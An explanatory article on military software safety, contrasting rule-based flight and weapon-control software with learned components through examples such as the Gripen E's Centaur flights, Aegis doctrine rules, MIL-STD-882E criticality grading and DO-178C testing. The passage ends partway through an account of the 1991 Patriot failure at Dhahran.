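# Why militaries keep rule-based software for safety-critical functions and use machine learning for mission support

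## What is the difference between rule-based and learned software in a weapon system?

Modern weapon systems depend on software to steer, sense, aim and plan. Most of that software is rule-based, meaning that engineers decide in advance how it will behave and write the behaviour down as explicit logic or equations. A growing share is learned. A learned component, such as a neural network, gets its behaviour from parameters, which are numbers that a training procedure has fitted to data or simulated experience. Armed forces have mostly kept rule-based software for functions whose failure could kill their own people or bystanders, such as flight control and weapon arming, and used learned components for tasks that inform or assist a mission, though there are exceptions.

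### The layers of one fighter

The Gripen E is a single-seat combat aircraft built by the Swedish company Saab. Its flight control software is the layer closest to the hardware. The aircraft is aerodynamically unstable by design, which makes it agile but impossible for a pilot to hold steady unaided. Many times a second, a computer reads the stick and the motion sensors and uses control laws to calculate how far to move each control surface. These laws are equations whose coefficients engineers chose for each combination of speed and altitude.

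Software for flight control, weapon release and collision avoidance is usually rule-based. On most combat aircraft, the software for arming and releasing weapons checks a list of conditions, typically that the pilot has switched on the master arm, that the wheels carry no weight, and that the pilot has pressed the release button. If any condition fails, the software does not release the weapon. For collision avoidance, the American F-16's software projects the flight path over a stored terrain map and pulls the aircraft up when too little room remains.

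Sensor processing uses both rule-based and learned software. Radar software still relies mostly on written equations to turn echoes into a track, an estimate of where an object is and how it is moving. Learned components are now used in the next step, to recognise what kind of object the track belongs to. Route planners have long used hand-written search methods, and learned components now help planning software to predict threats or rank options. In maintenance, models fitted to sensor logs estimate when a part will wear out, and a technician still inspects the part.

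The Gripen E became an exception in tactics. Saab (2025) announced in June that the aircraft had made three flights, the first on 28 May, with Centaur, a software agent from the German company Helsing. According to Saab, Centaur took control of the aircraft and carried out manoeuvres for combat beyond visual range, where opponents find each other by radar. Helsing's *Autonomous air dominance* attributes Centaur's skill to reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns to improve its score by trial and error. Centaur trained in simulation, for more than 500,000 flight hours according to Army Recognition's *Saab tests AI-controlled Gripen E fighter jet against human pilot*.

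Accounts of the flights differ on whether the learned component, Centaur, moved the aircraft or told the pilot how to move it. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with ‘Centaur’* reports that the first two flights were conducted through a simulator, and that on the third a pilot followed the agent's commands against a human-piloted Gripen D. Saab's account is first-hand, but Saab also sells the fighter. Centaur's role in firing weapons is less disputed. Defence Industry Europe's *Saab and Helsing achieve breakthrough in AI integration with Gripen E* reports that Centaur cued the pilot to fire and did not release weapons itself.

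Centaur also left the control laws in place. In European Security & Defence's *Saab flies Gripen E with AI* (2025), Saab said that the agent ran inside a standard aircraft's avionics and communicated with the flight control systems. Those systems remained separate software. Saab had a commercial reason for this separation well before Centaur flew. Acquisition Talk's *How the Saab Gripen fighter can rapidly develop and deploy software* (2022) explains that the Gripen E keeps flight-critical and mission-critical software apart so that Saab can update the mission software without recertifying the flight software. The US Air Force makes a similar division for its uncrewed combat aircraft. AFLCMC, its acquisition centre for aircraft, assigns "primary flight functions" to the vehicle's builder and tactical functions to a different supplier.

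### A rule and a network on the same radar track

Naval air defence offers unusually clear public examples of explicit rules for firing. Aegis, the US Navy's main shipboard air-defence system, uses "doctrine statements", which *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019) describes as if-then statements about a radar track. Their conditions cover the track's range, bearing, altitude, course, speed, closest point of approach and identity, its answer to an electronic friend-or-foe query, and whether it is in the air, on the surface or underwater. The crew writes the statements before a deployment, for the threats it expects, and should revise them when the ship moves to another region.

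Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey (2001), in *Integrated Ship Defense*, print an example from a related US Navy system, the Ship Self-Defense System, which protects aircraft carriers and amphibious ships. Put into sentences, the part that governs the ship's short-range missile comes to roughly this:

```
IF    the track is an air track
AND   radar is its source
AND   its identity meets the threshold "unknown"
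AND   its invalid encrypted friend-or-foe replies meet the threshold of 1
AND   its speed is at least 500 knots
AND   its track quality reaches the "Normal" level
THEN  order an engagement automatically, with 2 missiles authorised
```

The crew assigns the statement to a sector around the ship and can add limits on altitude and closest approach. The system is automated because a missile skimming the sea at half a nautical mile per second covers the ten miles from the horizon to the ship in 20 seconds, and a manual decision typically takes 15 seconds.

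One of the rule's conditions, track quality, is statistical. It is the logarithm of the average number of hours between false tracks of that kind. A radar detection of a type that turns out false once in 24 hours starts at log 24, or 1.38, and the figure rises with each later detection and falls with each miss. "Normal" stands for a fixed value that the ship's officers can relax to "Sensitive" if they would rather risk a false launch than a late one. Rule-based software can therefore handle uncertainty. The engineers wrote the formula themselves and chose the threshold to meet a stated limit on false engagements. *SSDS Mk 2 Combat System Integration* (Thomas, Bailey and colleagues, 2001) gives that limit as one in "many, many years".

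A very small neural network, with made-up weights, could score the same track for threat. Its inputs are speed *s* in thousands of knots, altitude *a* in tens of thousands of feet, and closest point of approach *c* in tens of thousands of yards. Two intermediate units combine the inputs, and a final formula converts the result into a score between 0 and 1.

```
h1    = max(0,  2.1s − 1.4a + 0.3c − 0.2)
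h2    = max(0, −0.9s + 0.8a + 1.7c + 0.1)
score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(3.2·h1 − 2.6·h2 − 0.8)))
```

For an object at 600 knots and 100 feet that will pass within 500 yards of the ship, *h1* is 1.061, *h2* is 0, and the score is 0.93. If the object slows to 510 knots, the score falls to 0.88, and at 490 knots it is 0.86. The network gives nearly the same score at those two lower speeds, although 510 knots meets the doctrine statement's speed condition and 490 knots fails it. Someone still has to set a rule for what score is high enough to act on.

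An engineer who reads the doctrine statement can tell which tracks will trigger a launch and which condition blocked one that did not. She knows to test at 499 and 501 knots because the limit is 500. If a commander wants the limit at 450, she changes one number and can work out in advance which extra tracks the rule will admit. She can also calculate the network's score for any track, but no single line in the network sets a speed limit. The 2.1 and the 3.2 both affect how it treats speed, neither comes with a reason she could check against a requirement, and retraining may change all eleven numbers at once. She could still plot by hand where this network's score crosses one half, but not for practical networks, which have thousands to billions of parameters.

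Each doctrine statement is easy to understand on its own, but a ship runs many of them, and together they can produce behaviour that the crew cannot predict. Montgomery interviewed operators of Aegis ships and found that they distrusted its automatic mode, partly because they did not understand how the statements interact inside the system and partly because the radar can miss real objects and report ones that are not there. In response, the Navy includes a human step before engagement in the statements themselves and provides a keyed switch that can disable the missile launchers.

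Real designs also combine the two kinds of software within a single function. Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj (2026), in *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction*, train three learned classifiers, two of them neural networks, to sort aerial tracks into eight types, including fighter, bomber and civilian airliner. Bombers and airliners move alike and return similar radar echoes, so a classifier easily confuses them. The researchers address this with a written formula. Suppose a classifier that is right 90% of the time gives a track probabilities of 0.5 for bomber, 0.4 for airliner and 0.1 for the rest. The formula first sets aside 0.1 as general doubt and scales the probabilities down to 0.45, 0.36 and 0.09. Because the figures for bomber and airliner are so close, it then moves most of their weight to a joint category, "bomber or airliner", which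 receives 0.72, leaving 0.05 for bomber and 0.04 for airliner.

Bhutia and colleagues use a classifier to identify the target type, then apply hand-written rules to the type and the geometry of the encounter to label the track hostile, non-hostile or suspicious. They report 88% accuracy for type and 93% for intent, but they generated their own data because no public dataset was available, so the figures are weak evidence of performance in real conditions. Even if the system performed as reported, it would be far better suited to advising a pilot than to launching a weapon automatically. Accuracy per track does not directly measure the time between false engagements, but a classifier that mislabels one track in eight would need extensive safeguards to limit false engagements to one in many years.

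### Deterministic is the wrong word for the difference

People in the field often call conventional software "deterministic" and contrast it with machine learning. Software is deterministic if it always gives the same output for the same input and internal state. The toy network above is deterministic because it returns 0.93 for the 600-knot track every time. The glossary of The Air Current, an aviation trade publication, likewise notes that a "frozen" model on suitable hardware may be deterministic. The hardware matters because some processors add numbers in a varying order, so rounding differs slightly from run to run. Conventional programs can also be nondeterministic, for example when two processes use the same memory and the result depends on which reaches it first.

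People specify the behaviour of rule-based software, whereas learned software acquires its behaviour through training. For the 500-knot limit, there is a requirement, a person who approved it, and a line of code that a reviewer can check against the requirement. For the network, people specify the training data, the structure and the quantity to optimise, and the fitting procedure determines the rest. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because control laws contain coefficients that come from wind-tunnel measurements. But an engineer chose the form of the equation and can say what each coefficient stands for, which nobody can normally do for the weights of a large network.

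A learned model may or may not go on learning after it is installed. A frozen model keeps the same parameters, and if its developers want it to behave differently, they train, test and install a new version, as with any software update. A model that goes on learning in use adjusts its parameters as new data arrive, so the software may change during a flight and earlier test results may no longer hold. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, does not require learning in use, because the model can be trained in a simulator and frozen before it flies. Civil regulators have started with the easier case. The Air Current reports that the first version of ARP6983, a planned standard for certifying learned components in civil aircraft, will cover only frozen models that learned from labelled examples. That would exclude models trained by reinforcement learning, even if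 they are frozen.

### Safety-critical, mission-critical and mission support

A mishap is an unplanned event that causes death, injury, or damage to equipment or the environment. A missile leaving its rail during refuelling is a mishap, but the same missile destroying the target its crew chose is not, because that damage is intended. The US military's safety standard, the Department of Defense's *System Safety*, is therefore meant to protect people and property from accidental harm.

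A safety-critical function is one whose failure or faulty behaviour could lead to a mishap in either of the two most severe categories on the military's formal severity scale. A mission-critical function is one whose loss would make the mission fail or reduce its effectiveness, whether or not anyone is in danger. Mission support covers tasks that inform or assist the mission without directly controlling the vehicle or the weapon.

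A function can be mission-critical without being safety-critical. If the image-processing software in a reconnaissance aircraft's camera fails during a flight, the mission fails because the pilot returns without pictures, but nobody is hurt. Weapon release is both mission-critical and safety-critical because it can fail in two ways. The weapon may not release on command, which makes the mission fail, or it may release without a command over the pilot's own airfield, which can kill people.

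On Saab's account of the flights, Centaur directly controlled the vehicle, so by these definitions it was more than mission support. Target recognition can also affect a safety-critical function, even though it only produces a label. The ship's firing rule has a condition for identity, and if a learned classifier supplies that identity, its mistakes can affect whether the launcher fires, even when the rule works exactly as its engineers wrote it.

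## How do armed forces decide which functions are safety-critical?

Engineers decide whether a function is safety-critical by working backwards from possible accidents. In the United States they follow MIL-STD-882E, the system-safety standard that the Department of Defense issued in May 2012 for all its branches. They list the ways a system could kill, injure or destroy by accident, then grade how bad each accident would be and how directly the software could cause it. Together, the grades determine how much analysis and testing the software needs. The same grading applies whether engineers wrote the software's behaviour or a training procedure produced it. The standard defines software to include data as well as instructions, so a neural network's parameters count as software.

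### Hazards and severity

Suppose an air base buys a gun to shoot down small drones. A camera films the sky, and a frozen neural network labels each object "drone", "bird" or "crewed aircraft".

The engineers first identify hazards, which are conditions that could lead to a mishap. For example, if the gun is armed while the network labels a friendly helicopter "drone", the mishap would be the gun shooting the helicopter down. The engineers look for hazards in the hardware, the software and the way people use the system. They enter each one in a log that the contractor and the government share, and the programme office maintains the log for as long as the gun is in service.

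Next they grade severity, using four classes.

| Severity | Harm to people | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injury or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | $1 million to just under $10 million |
| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | $100,000 to just under $1 million |
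| Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working day | Under $100,000 |

Environmental damage has its own thresholds, and meeting any one threshold is enough to place a mishap in a class. A single death makes a mishap Catastrophic, which is the top class, so the helicopter case belongs there.

The money column matters for uncrewed aircraft because losing a $30 million drone is Catastrophic even if it falls in an empty desert, while losing a $50,000 drone there is Negligible. Software that flies a cheap aircraft over an empty range therefore starts with a much lower grade than the same software in an expensive one.

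The top two classes make a function safety-critical, although the standard's wording covers only functions whose failure "will directly result" in such a mishap. If an operator reads the network's label before the gun fires, a contractor could argue that the network's error no longer leads directly to the crash. The Department closes most of this gap with a second term, "safety-critical item", which covers any hardware or software that could contribute to a Catastrophic or Critical hazard. The network in the gun qualifies with or without an operator, although the operator can change the next grade.

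### Control in place of probability

For hardware, engineers grade a possible mishap by severity and probability, then use a chart to convert the two grades into a risk level. They can use failure records to estimate how often a part in the gun's mounting will break. A Catastrophic mishap with a probability below one in a million still counts as a Medium risk.

The Department does not let engineers rely on this method for software. Most military software has a single application and no useful failure history, so its probability of failure is "difficult at best" to determine. A trained network is an awkward case, since its developers do measure how often it errs on test images. That figure holds only where conditions resemble the test, however, and the standard has no step for using it. Engineers instead grade how much control the software has over the hazard, in five software control categories:

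1. **Autonomous.** The software controls potentially hazardous hardware, and no person or device has a planned way to step in before the mishap.
2. **Semi-autonomous.** The software controls the hardware but leaves time for an independent safety mechanism to intervene. This category also covers a display to which an operator must respond at once, with a set action, to prevent the mishap.
3. **Redundant fault tolerant.** The software issues a command that a person or separate device must complete, or it supplies information for critical decisions. Either way, the system must also have redundant, independent protection against each hazardous condition.
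4. **Influential.** The software informs an operator's decisions, but the operator does not have to act on it to avoid a mishap.
5. **No safety impact.** The software neither controls anything hazardous nor supplies information that matters to safety.

The engineers then read a number, the software criticality index, off this matrix:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
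|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the level of rigor. At index 1, the programme must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth for safety. At index 2 it can skip the code analysis, and at index 3 it can skip the design analysis as well. At index 4 it only has to run safety-specific tests, and at index 5 it doesn't have to do any safety work.

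A learned component can enter service at index 1 without the full analysis if an official formally accepts the risk. When a programme leaves out work required for index 1, its manager must record a High risk and then either pay for the missing work or ask a more senior official to accept the risk. A representative of the system's future users must agree before anyone accepts a High or Serious risk.

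### One classifier in four jobs

The network in the gun could do several jobs with the same parameters and the same error rate.

In the first design, the gun fires as soon as the network classifies a target as a drone, and nobody has time to stop it, so the network is in category 1. The mishap is rated Catastrophic, which makes the index 1, and the programme must do every kind of analysis, including analysis of the code.

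In the second design, a written rule fires the gun at any radar track that is small, low and slow. The network watches for helicopters and flashes a warning when it detects one, and the operator must then press "cease fire" at once. The network now controls nothing, but it is still in category 2 because if it misses a helicopter, the operator gets no warning and the gun keeps firing. The index also stays at 1. Relying on an operator would move it to the less critical level of 2 only if the worst outcome were Critical, for instance if the gun could hit only an empty aircraft worth $5 million.

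In the third design, the operator decides when to fire. She sees the network's label alongside the radar track, the aircraft's transponder reply and the day's flight schedule, and a separate circuit locks the gun whenever a friendly reply arrives. These changes move the network to category 3 and the index to 2, so the programme no longer has to analyse the code.

In the fourth design, the network only suggests which of several cameras the operator should look at first, and she identifies every target by other means. This looks like category 4, with an index of 3. The grade is debatable because the standard's wording limits category 4 to "safety-related" information, a term the Department reserves for Marginal and Negligible mishaps, yet the matrix includes a cell for category 4 with a Catastrophic mishap.

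| Job of the network | Category | Index if a crewed aircraft is at risk | Required analysis, besides in-depth safety testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires the gun itself | 1 | 1 | Requirements, architecture, design, code |
| Gives a warning that the operator must obey at once | 2 | 1 | Requirements, architecture, design, code |
| Gives one piece of evidence among several, with a separate lock on the gun | 3 | 2 | Requirements, architecture, design |
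| Suggests where to look | 4 | 3 | Requirements, architecture |

The matrix requires less safety work when software has less direct control over the weapon. A contractor can save money by giving rule-based software less control, but it can also pay for the code analysis and keep the software in control. For a learned component, that analysis may be impossible at any price, so the contractor has a much stronger reason to give the component an advisory role. The matrix therefore favours rule-based software, although it was not designed to.

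### The Navy's advice to reduce autonomy

US Navy engineers presented *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021) at a Naval Postgraduate School symposium, with funding from the office that oversees the safety of naval weapons. They argued that existing methods for analysing conventional code cannot be used on a trained system, and that trying every input would take too long even for a small one. If a learned function could cause a Catastrophic mishap at index 1, they wrote, doing all the work required at that index would likely be impossible. Until better methods exist, they considered it most effective to make the function less critical to safety by reducing either the severity of the mishap or the software's control, and they recommended category 3 as the goal.

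The engineers developed their advice using a fictional programme in which two robots must each deliver a hazardous package to the same recipient at the same moment. The robots ride part of the way on pickup trucks, then walk. Satellite navigation guides them until a switch transfers control to a neural network, which looks for the recipient's side profile. The engineers called this network a "seeker", a term from missile guidance, and graded delivery to the wrong person as Catastrophic.

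The engineers found that the first half of the standard's procedure worked without change, because severity, control category and index came out the same whether or not the function was learned. They therefore added questions after the grading. Developers should first establish whether a function counts as learned, meaning that they built it from approximations, such as simulated data, or from a sample smaller than the full range of cases. They should then explain why conventional code would not suffice. Finally, they should document whether a person or a conventional device could check the output and, if not, describe the model's weaknesses, the source of its training data and any outside review. The engineers' other recommendations cover corrupted inputs and how well the training data match the conditions of use. They wrote that their two tests for a learned function also show why such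 algorithms "need to be avoided in critical functions".

*Tips for CDRLs/Requirements when Acquiring/Developing AI-Enabled Systems* (Nagy, 2022) proposes addressing some of these questions in contract documents. Developers would write a report justifying the algorithm's level of autonomy and explaining why a lower level would not meet the need. This would put the burden of proof on whoever wants the model to act alone. Both papers give their authors' views, not Navy policy.

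Moving software from category 2 to category 3 helps less than it seems to. For a Catastrophic mishap, the move changes the index from 1 to 2, which removes the code analysis but keeps the design analysis. Nagy and Sivapragasam listed as an open question what it means to analyse the architecture, design or code of a network that its own developer barely understands, and that question is nearly as hard at index 2 as at index 1. A programme must reach index 3 to avoid the design analysis, which for a Catastrophic mishap requires category 4. Nagy and Sivapragasam did not think software that supplies safety-critical information about such a mishap could be placed in category 4, and treated category 3 as the safest category it could get.

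Nagy also defined work that developers can do on a learned component. Green (2023) reports in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* that Nagy's guidelines contain fourteen tasks, covering requirements, architecture, algorithm design, algorithm code and testing. Each task consists of questions for developers to answer about the function's safety and reliability. Good answers would give a reviewer more confidence in the gun's network, but they would not show that it never mistakes a helicopter for a drone.

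### Does the human check deserve its credit?

Suppose the network mislabels one crewed aircraft in 1,000 as a drone, and an operator added to check its labels catches nine of every ten such errors. The gun would then fire on one crewed aircraft in 10,000. But that rate is correct only if the operator's mistakes are unrelated to the network's. Low sun and haze are likely to cause mistakes by both, especially if she is looking at the same camera picture. If she catches only half the errors in those conditions, the rate is one in 2,000, and her check reduces errors twofold instead of the tenfold the programme claimed.

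Time also limits the operator's check. Against the sea-skimming missile described earlier, an operator who takes the typical time to decide has only five seconds left to question what the screen shows. Category 2 is based on the assumption that an operator who must respond to a display has enough time to do so. The standard's wording states the reverse, "the time available does not exceed the time required", but the intention is clear enough.

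The Department's guidance is inconsistent about how far to rely on people to prevent mishaps. The standard ranks ways of reducing risk from most to least effective. Designing the hazard out comes first, followed by changing the design to reduce the risk, engineered safety devices and warning devices. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment come last, and programmes should avoid relying on them alone for Catastrophic or Critical hazards. However, a non-mandatory appendix gives a human action the same weight as an interlock, a device that physically blocks the hazardous step. The appendix rates the risk from a software defect by how many independent safeguards remain to prevent a Catastrophic or Critical mishap. The risk is High with none, Serious with one, Medium with two and Low with three.

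Unlike an interlock, a human operator can get bored or come to trust the machine. Green lists three ways operators can contribute to an AI system's failure: they may lose trust in it, trust it too much or ignore it. A contractor that adds an operator to the design must therefore also add new hazards to the hazard log.

A human check should count as a safeguard when the operator has evidence that does not come from the model, enough time to use it, and a real ability to refuse. Category 3 already comes close to this standard because it calls for redundant, independent protection as well as someone to complete the command, so a "confirm" button alone is not enough. Outsiders find it hard to judge how strictly reviewers apply the category because programmes rarely publish their hazard assessments.

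A grade can become outdated even if the software has not changed. If the base later connects the advisory network to a second system that uses its labels to aim the gun, the network is no longer just advisory. It will still have its advisory grade until engineers re-evaluate its control category, which the standard instructs them to do when older software joins a larger group of systems.

### Mission-critical functions

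The Department defines mission-critical functions separately, in its Instruction 5200.44 on trusted systems and networks. The instruction is mainly about sabotage, such as a supplier putting malicious code or counterfeit chips into a weapon. A mission-critical function gets supply-chain protection, but this status has no effect on its criticality index.

If the drone gun's network labels an attacking drone "bird", the gun does not fire and people on the base may die. The enemy intended those deaths, so engineers would normally count this as a mission failure, not a mishap. The index therefore reflects only the danger of firing at the wrong object. Adding an operator to confirm each shot reduces that danger and improves the grade, but it also slows the gun, which lets more drones through. A commander has to weigh both kinds of error.

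### The British safety case

The British Ministry of Defence relies less on a matrix and more on argument. Defence Standard 00-056 covers the safety of whole systems, and Defence Standard 00-055 covers software and other programmable parts. The contractor must produce a safety case, which the Ministry has defined as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. British practice also requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable, so the contractor must explain why it did not take further precautions.

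The Ministry once prescribed methods in much more detail. Its 1990s software standard required contractors to use formal methods for the most critical software, which meant proving mathematically that a program met its specification. In the 2000s the Ministry began setting goals instead and letting contractors show how they had met them.

For the drone gun, the contractor might claim that the system will not fire on a crewed aircraft because the transponder lock and the operator together catch the network's errors. The contractor would need evidence for each step, such as trials in which operators had to spot mislabelled helicopters in haze. An assessor could reject the claim if the trials took place only in clear weather. Under the US matrix, the operator's presence helps lower the index before anyone has measured her performance. The British approach gives her only as much credit as the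 evidence supports, which is a fairer way to value a human check. It can also allow learned components, since no fixed list of tasks rules them out in advance.

The weakness of this approach is that people can write a persuasive argument for an unsafe machine. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the case had missed dangers it should have caught, partly because the people who wrote it assumed from the start that an aircraft with such a long service record was safe. A developer could make the same mistake with a network that has performed well in trials.

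### The Army's AI levels and control actions

The US Army's Aviation and Missile Command is adapting the American procedure to AI. Mutuel, in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, sorts such systems into six levels, which match those of the European Union's civil aviation safety agency:

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 1A | Augments human abilities |
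| 1B | Helps a person to think through a decision |
| 2A | Cooperates with a person |
| 2B | Collaborates with a person |
| 3A | Decides or acts, and a person can override it |
| 3B | Decides or acts, and nobody can override it |

The command's safety office expects to handle requests to deploy systems at levels 1 through 3A. It seems nobody there expects a level 3B system soon.

These levels describe how people and the AI share the work, and they do not correspond directly to control categories. In the gun's second design, the network only warns the operator, which sounds like level 1. But the network still has a criticality index of 1, because the operator must obey the warning at once. An official who knew only the AI level could badly underestimate the danger.

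Mutuel also recommends looking for hazards with system-theoretic process analysis, or STPA. Traditional methods mostly start from a part that fails, whereas STPA starts from the commands that people and machines give and can find accidents in which every part works as intended. The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each process and what feedback comes back. Next they ask how each command could be unsafe. Finally, they work out why a person or machine might give an unsafe command, or why a correct command might not take effect.

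A command can be unsafe in four ways, which are easy to see with the gun's order to fire:

- The gun does not fire at an attacking drone.
- The gun fires at a helicopter.
- The gun fires too late, when the drone is already over a row of parked aircraft.
- The gun goes on firing after a friendly aircraft has entered the area.

Analysts ask the same questions about the operator's "cease fire" command. They might find that she gives it too late because the video on her screen runs two seconds behind events. A search for failed parts could easily miss this, because none of the camera, the network or the operator has failed. Unlike the matrix, the method also examines the human check as closely as the software.

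Mutuel reports that the Army applied STPA to its future helicopter programmes, where it revealed missing interfaces between systems and produced new test cases. She calls such analyses a way forward but "not a complete solution". STPA can show that a false "drone" label would be dangerous in a given setting, but not how often the network will produce one. The command has begun to update its software-safety regulation, AMCOM Regulation 385-17, and plans changes for AI in how it grades severity and control, sets the level of rigor and handles defects.

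### Has the Department issued MIL-STD-882F?

The Air Force, which maintains MIL-STD-882, drafted a revision, MIL-STD-882F, in January 2021. Green quotes the cover letter, which called the existing guidance on machine learning and AI "woefully lacking". The revision was to include an AI criticality matrix and an AI criticality index, but both were unfinished in the draft. Public catalogues and recent military documents show no sign of the revision.

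The next month, the Department decided to set up a joint working group and reopened the question of whether it should have its own standard. US law requires federal agencies to use outside standards where practical. The group looked at 31 candidate standards, found one worth a full evaluation, and rejected it in December 2022 (Hales, 2023, *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*). Among other faults, the rejected standard had no mandatory risk matrix and too little guidance on analysing hardware, software and people together.

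The Department amended the existing standard on 27 September 2023, in an edition called Change 1. The amendments Hales lists concern civilian harm, along with minor updates and clarifications. The list includes no new guidance on AI and no change to the severity classes, the control categories or the matrix. A year later, DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a technical group had found 62 gaps in the standard. The Department had still not decided whether to revise it, cancel it or combine it with outside standards. The Air Force would publish 882F only if senior officials approved a revision. It would do so in stages and then plan an 882G.

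GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), an entry in a commercial catalogue of standards, lists Change 1 as the latest edition of MIL-STD-882E. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a safety supplement dated 1 May, still cites that standard. American engineers grading a machine-learning component therefore use a matrix from 2012, along with any extra guidance from their own service.

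## What must conventional safety-critical software prove, and how does it still fail?

Flight testing alone cannot show that flight control software is safe. To be 95% confident that a program fails less than once in a million hours, testers would have to fly it for about three million hours without a failure, and start again after every change. Developers therefore have to supply evidence of how they wrote and checked the program. Two documents shape most of that evidence for aircraft: DO-178C, a civil guide to developing aircraft software, and MIL-HDBK-516C, the US military's handbook of criteria for judging whether an aircraft is safe to fly.

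### From requirement to code to test

RTCA, an American aviation standards body, publishes DO-178C, and EUROCAE publishes the same text in Europe as *Software considerations in airborne systems and equipment certification* (2012). Developers first assign the software a level from A to E, based on the worst consequence of its failure. Level A is for software whose failure could destroy the aircraft and kill the people aboard. This software must meet 71 objectives, and for 30 of them someone other than the author must do the checking.

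An aircraft might have a horn that warns a pilot who is about to land with the wheels up. The requirement might be to sound the horn if the landing gear is up and either the flaps are down or the throttle is at idle. Engineers break this into detailed requirements, such as how far back the throttle lever must be to count as "idle", and programmers write code from those. At each step they record which code implements each requirement and which tests check it.

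Reviewers must be able to follow the links from each requirement to its code, to check that every requirement was implemented, and from any line of code back to the requirement it serves. Richard Jaenicke of Green Hills Software, which sells operating systems for aircraft, wrote in Military Embedded Systems' *DO-178 continues to adapt to emerging digital technologies* (2021) that "each line of code must trace back to a specific requirement". If a line has no requirement, developers must write the missing one, delete the line, or show that it cannot run in this aircraft. The last option exists because manufacturers often sell several versions of a product. NASA calls lines that serve only other configurations "deactivated code".

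Testers write their tests from the requirements, because tests written from the code would only confirm what the code does. They try ordinary cases as well as the illegal inputs and abnormal conditions described in Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C*. To test the horn, they might enter a throttle position of minus 40% or disconnect the flap sensor.

A correct answer that arrives late can also crash an unstable aircraft. A flight control program that runs 80 times a second has 12.5 milliseconds for each cycle, and its developers must show that even the slowest path through the code fits within that time. Rapita Systems, which sells tools for this analysis, lists this analysis among the requirements of MIL-HDBK-516C. The analysis has become harder because modern processors have several cores that share memory. One core may have to wait while another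 uses the memory, and the delay depends on what the other programs are doing. Jaenicke called this "not a problem that you can test your way out of". The U.S. Air Force, whose older aircraft computers had one core each, drafted separate verification standards for multicore processors in August 2022.

Section 15 of MIL-HDBK-516C covers both computers and the software that runs on them. Its European counterpart is the European Defence Agency's *European Military Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2018), which the Italian Ministry of Defence (2025) attaches to its own airworthiness rules. Under the European criteria, no single failure may stop safety-critical processing. The computers must keep operating safely when a neighbouring system sends corrupted data or stops sending, and the crew must get a warning if the aircraft loses a flight-critical processor or its backup. Developers must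 trace each safety-critical function through all the hardware and software that supports it, and verify it again for each configuration they release for flight. They must also validate the simulators they test with, and track every safety-critical fault they find until they have corrected it or made it harmless.

Armed forces have some freedom in how much of DO-178C they apply. Even for civil aircraft, EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) treats DO-178C as only one acceptable way to comply with the law. Vance Hilderman, whose company sells DO-178C templates, told Military Embedded Systems in 2021 that militaries around the world were treating it as "almost mandatory". Jaenicke said in the same article that most uncrewed aircraft programs were finding a way around it.

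### Testing "A and (B or C)"

A set of tests can check every requirement and still leave some of the code untested. Developers therefore measure structural coverage, or how much of the code the tests have run. The simpler measures track whether the tests have called each function, executed each statement and taken each branch. Level A software needs the strictest measure, modified condition/decision coverage. For every decision in the code, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome while the other conditions stay the same. NASA requires 100% on this measure for its safety-critical software because untested logic is an unknown risk.

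The horn's decision has the form "A and (B or C)". Four tests are enough:

| Test | A: gear is up | B: flaps are down | C: throttle is at idle | Horn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | True | True | False | Sounds |
| FTF | False | True | False | Silent |
| TFF | True | False | False | Silent |
| TFT | True | False | True | Sounds |

TTF and FTF differ only in A, and the horn changes, which shows that A can affect the outcome on its own. TTF and TFF show the same for B, and TFT and TFF for C. This takes four tests, whereas testing every combination would take eight. The difference grows quickly with the number of conditions. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations, but 11 tests can be enough.

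Branch coverage would need only two tests here, such as TTF and FTF. If the programmer forgot the throttle and wrote "A and B", the program would pass both. TFT would expose the mistake because the horn should sound but wouldn't.

The four tests can still miss an error. If the programmer writes "exactly one of B and C" where the requirement means "B or C or both", the program still gives the right answer on all four tests, and each condition still changes the outcome on its own, so coverage is 100%. The horn fails only when the gear is up, the flaps are down and the throttle is at idle, which is when the pilot is about to land on the aircraft's belly. A reviewer who compares the code with the requirement ought to notice the error, and a sensible tester would try that case, but neither would learn of the problem from the coverage figure.

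### The clock error at Dhahran

Patriot is the US Army's mobile air-defence missile system. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 Americans. It wounded another 97, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. The Patriot battery meant to protect the air base never fired. The General Accounting Office investigated for Congress, and its report, *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), traced the failure to a rounding error.

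When Patriot's radar detected a possible Scud, the computer predicted where the object would be next and processed only the echoes from that area, called the range gate. The prediction depended on the object's speed and the time. The system's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the computer had to convert the count into seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals. The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so it dropped the remaining binary digits.

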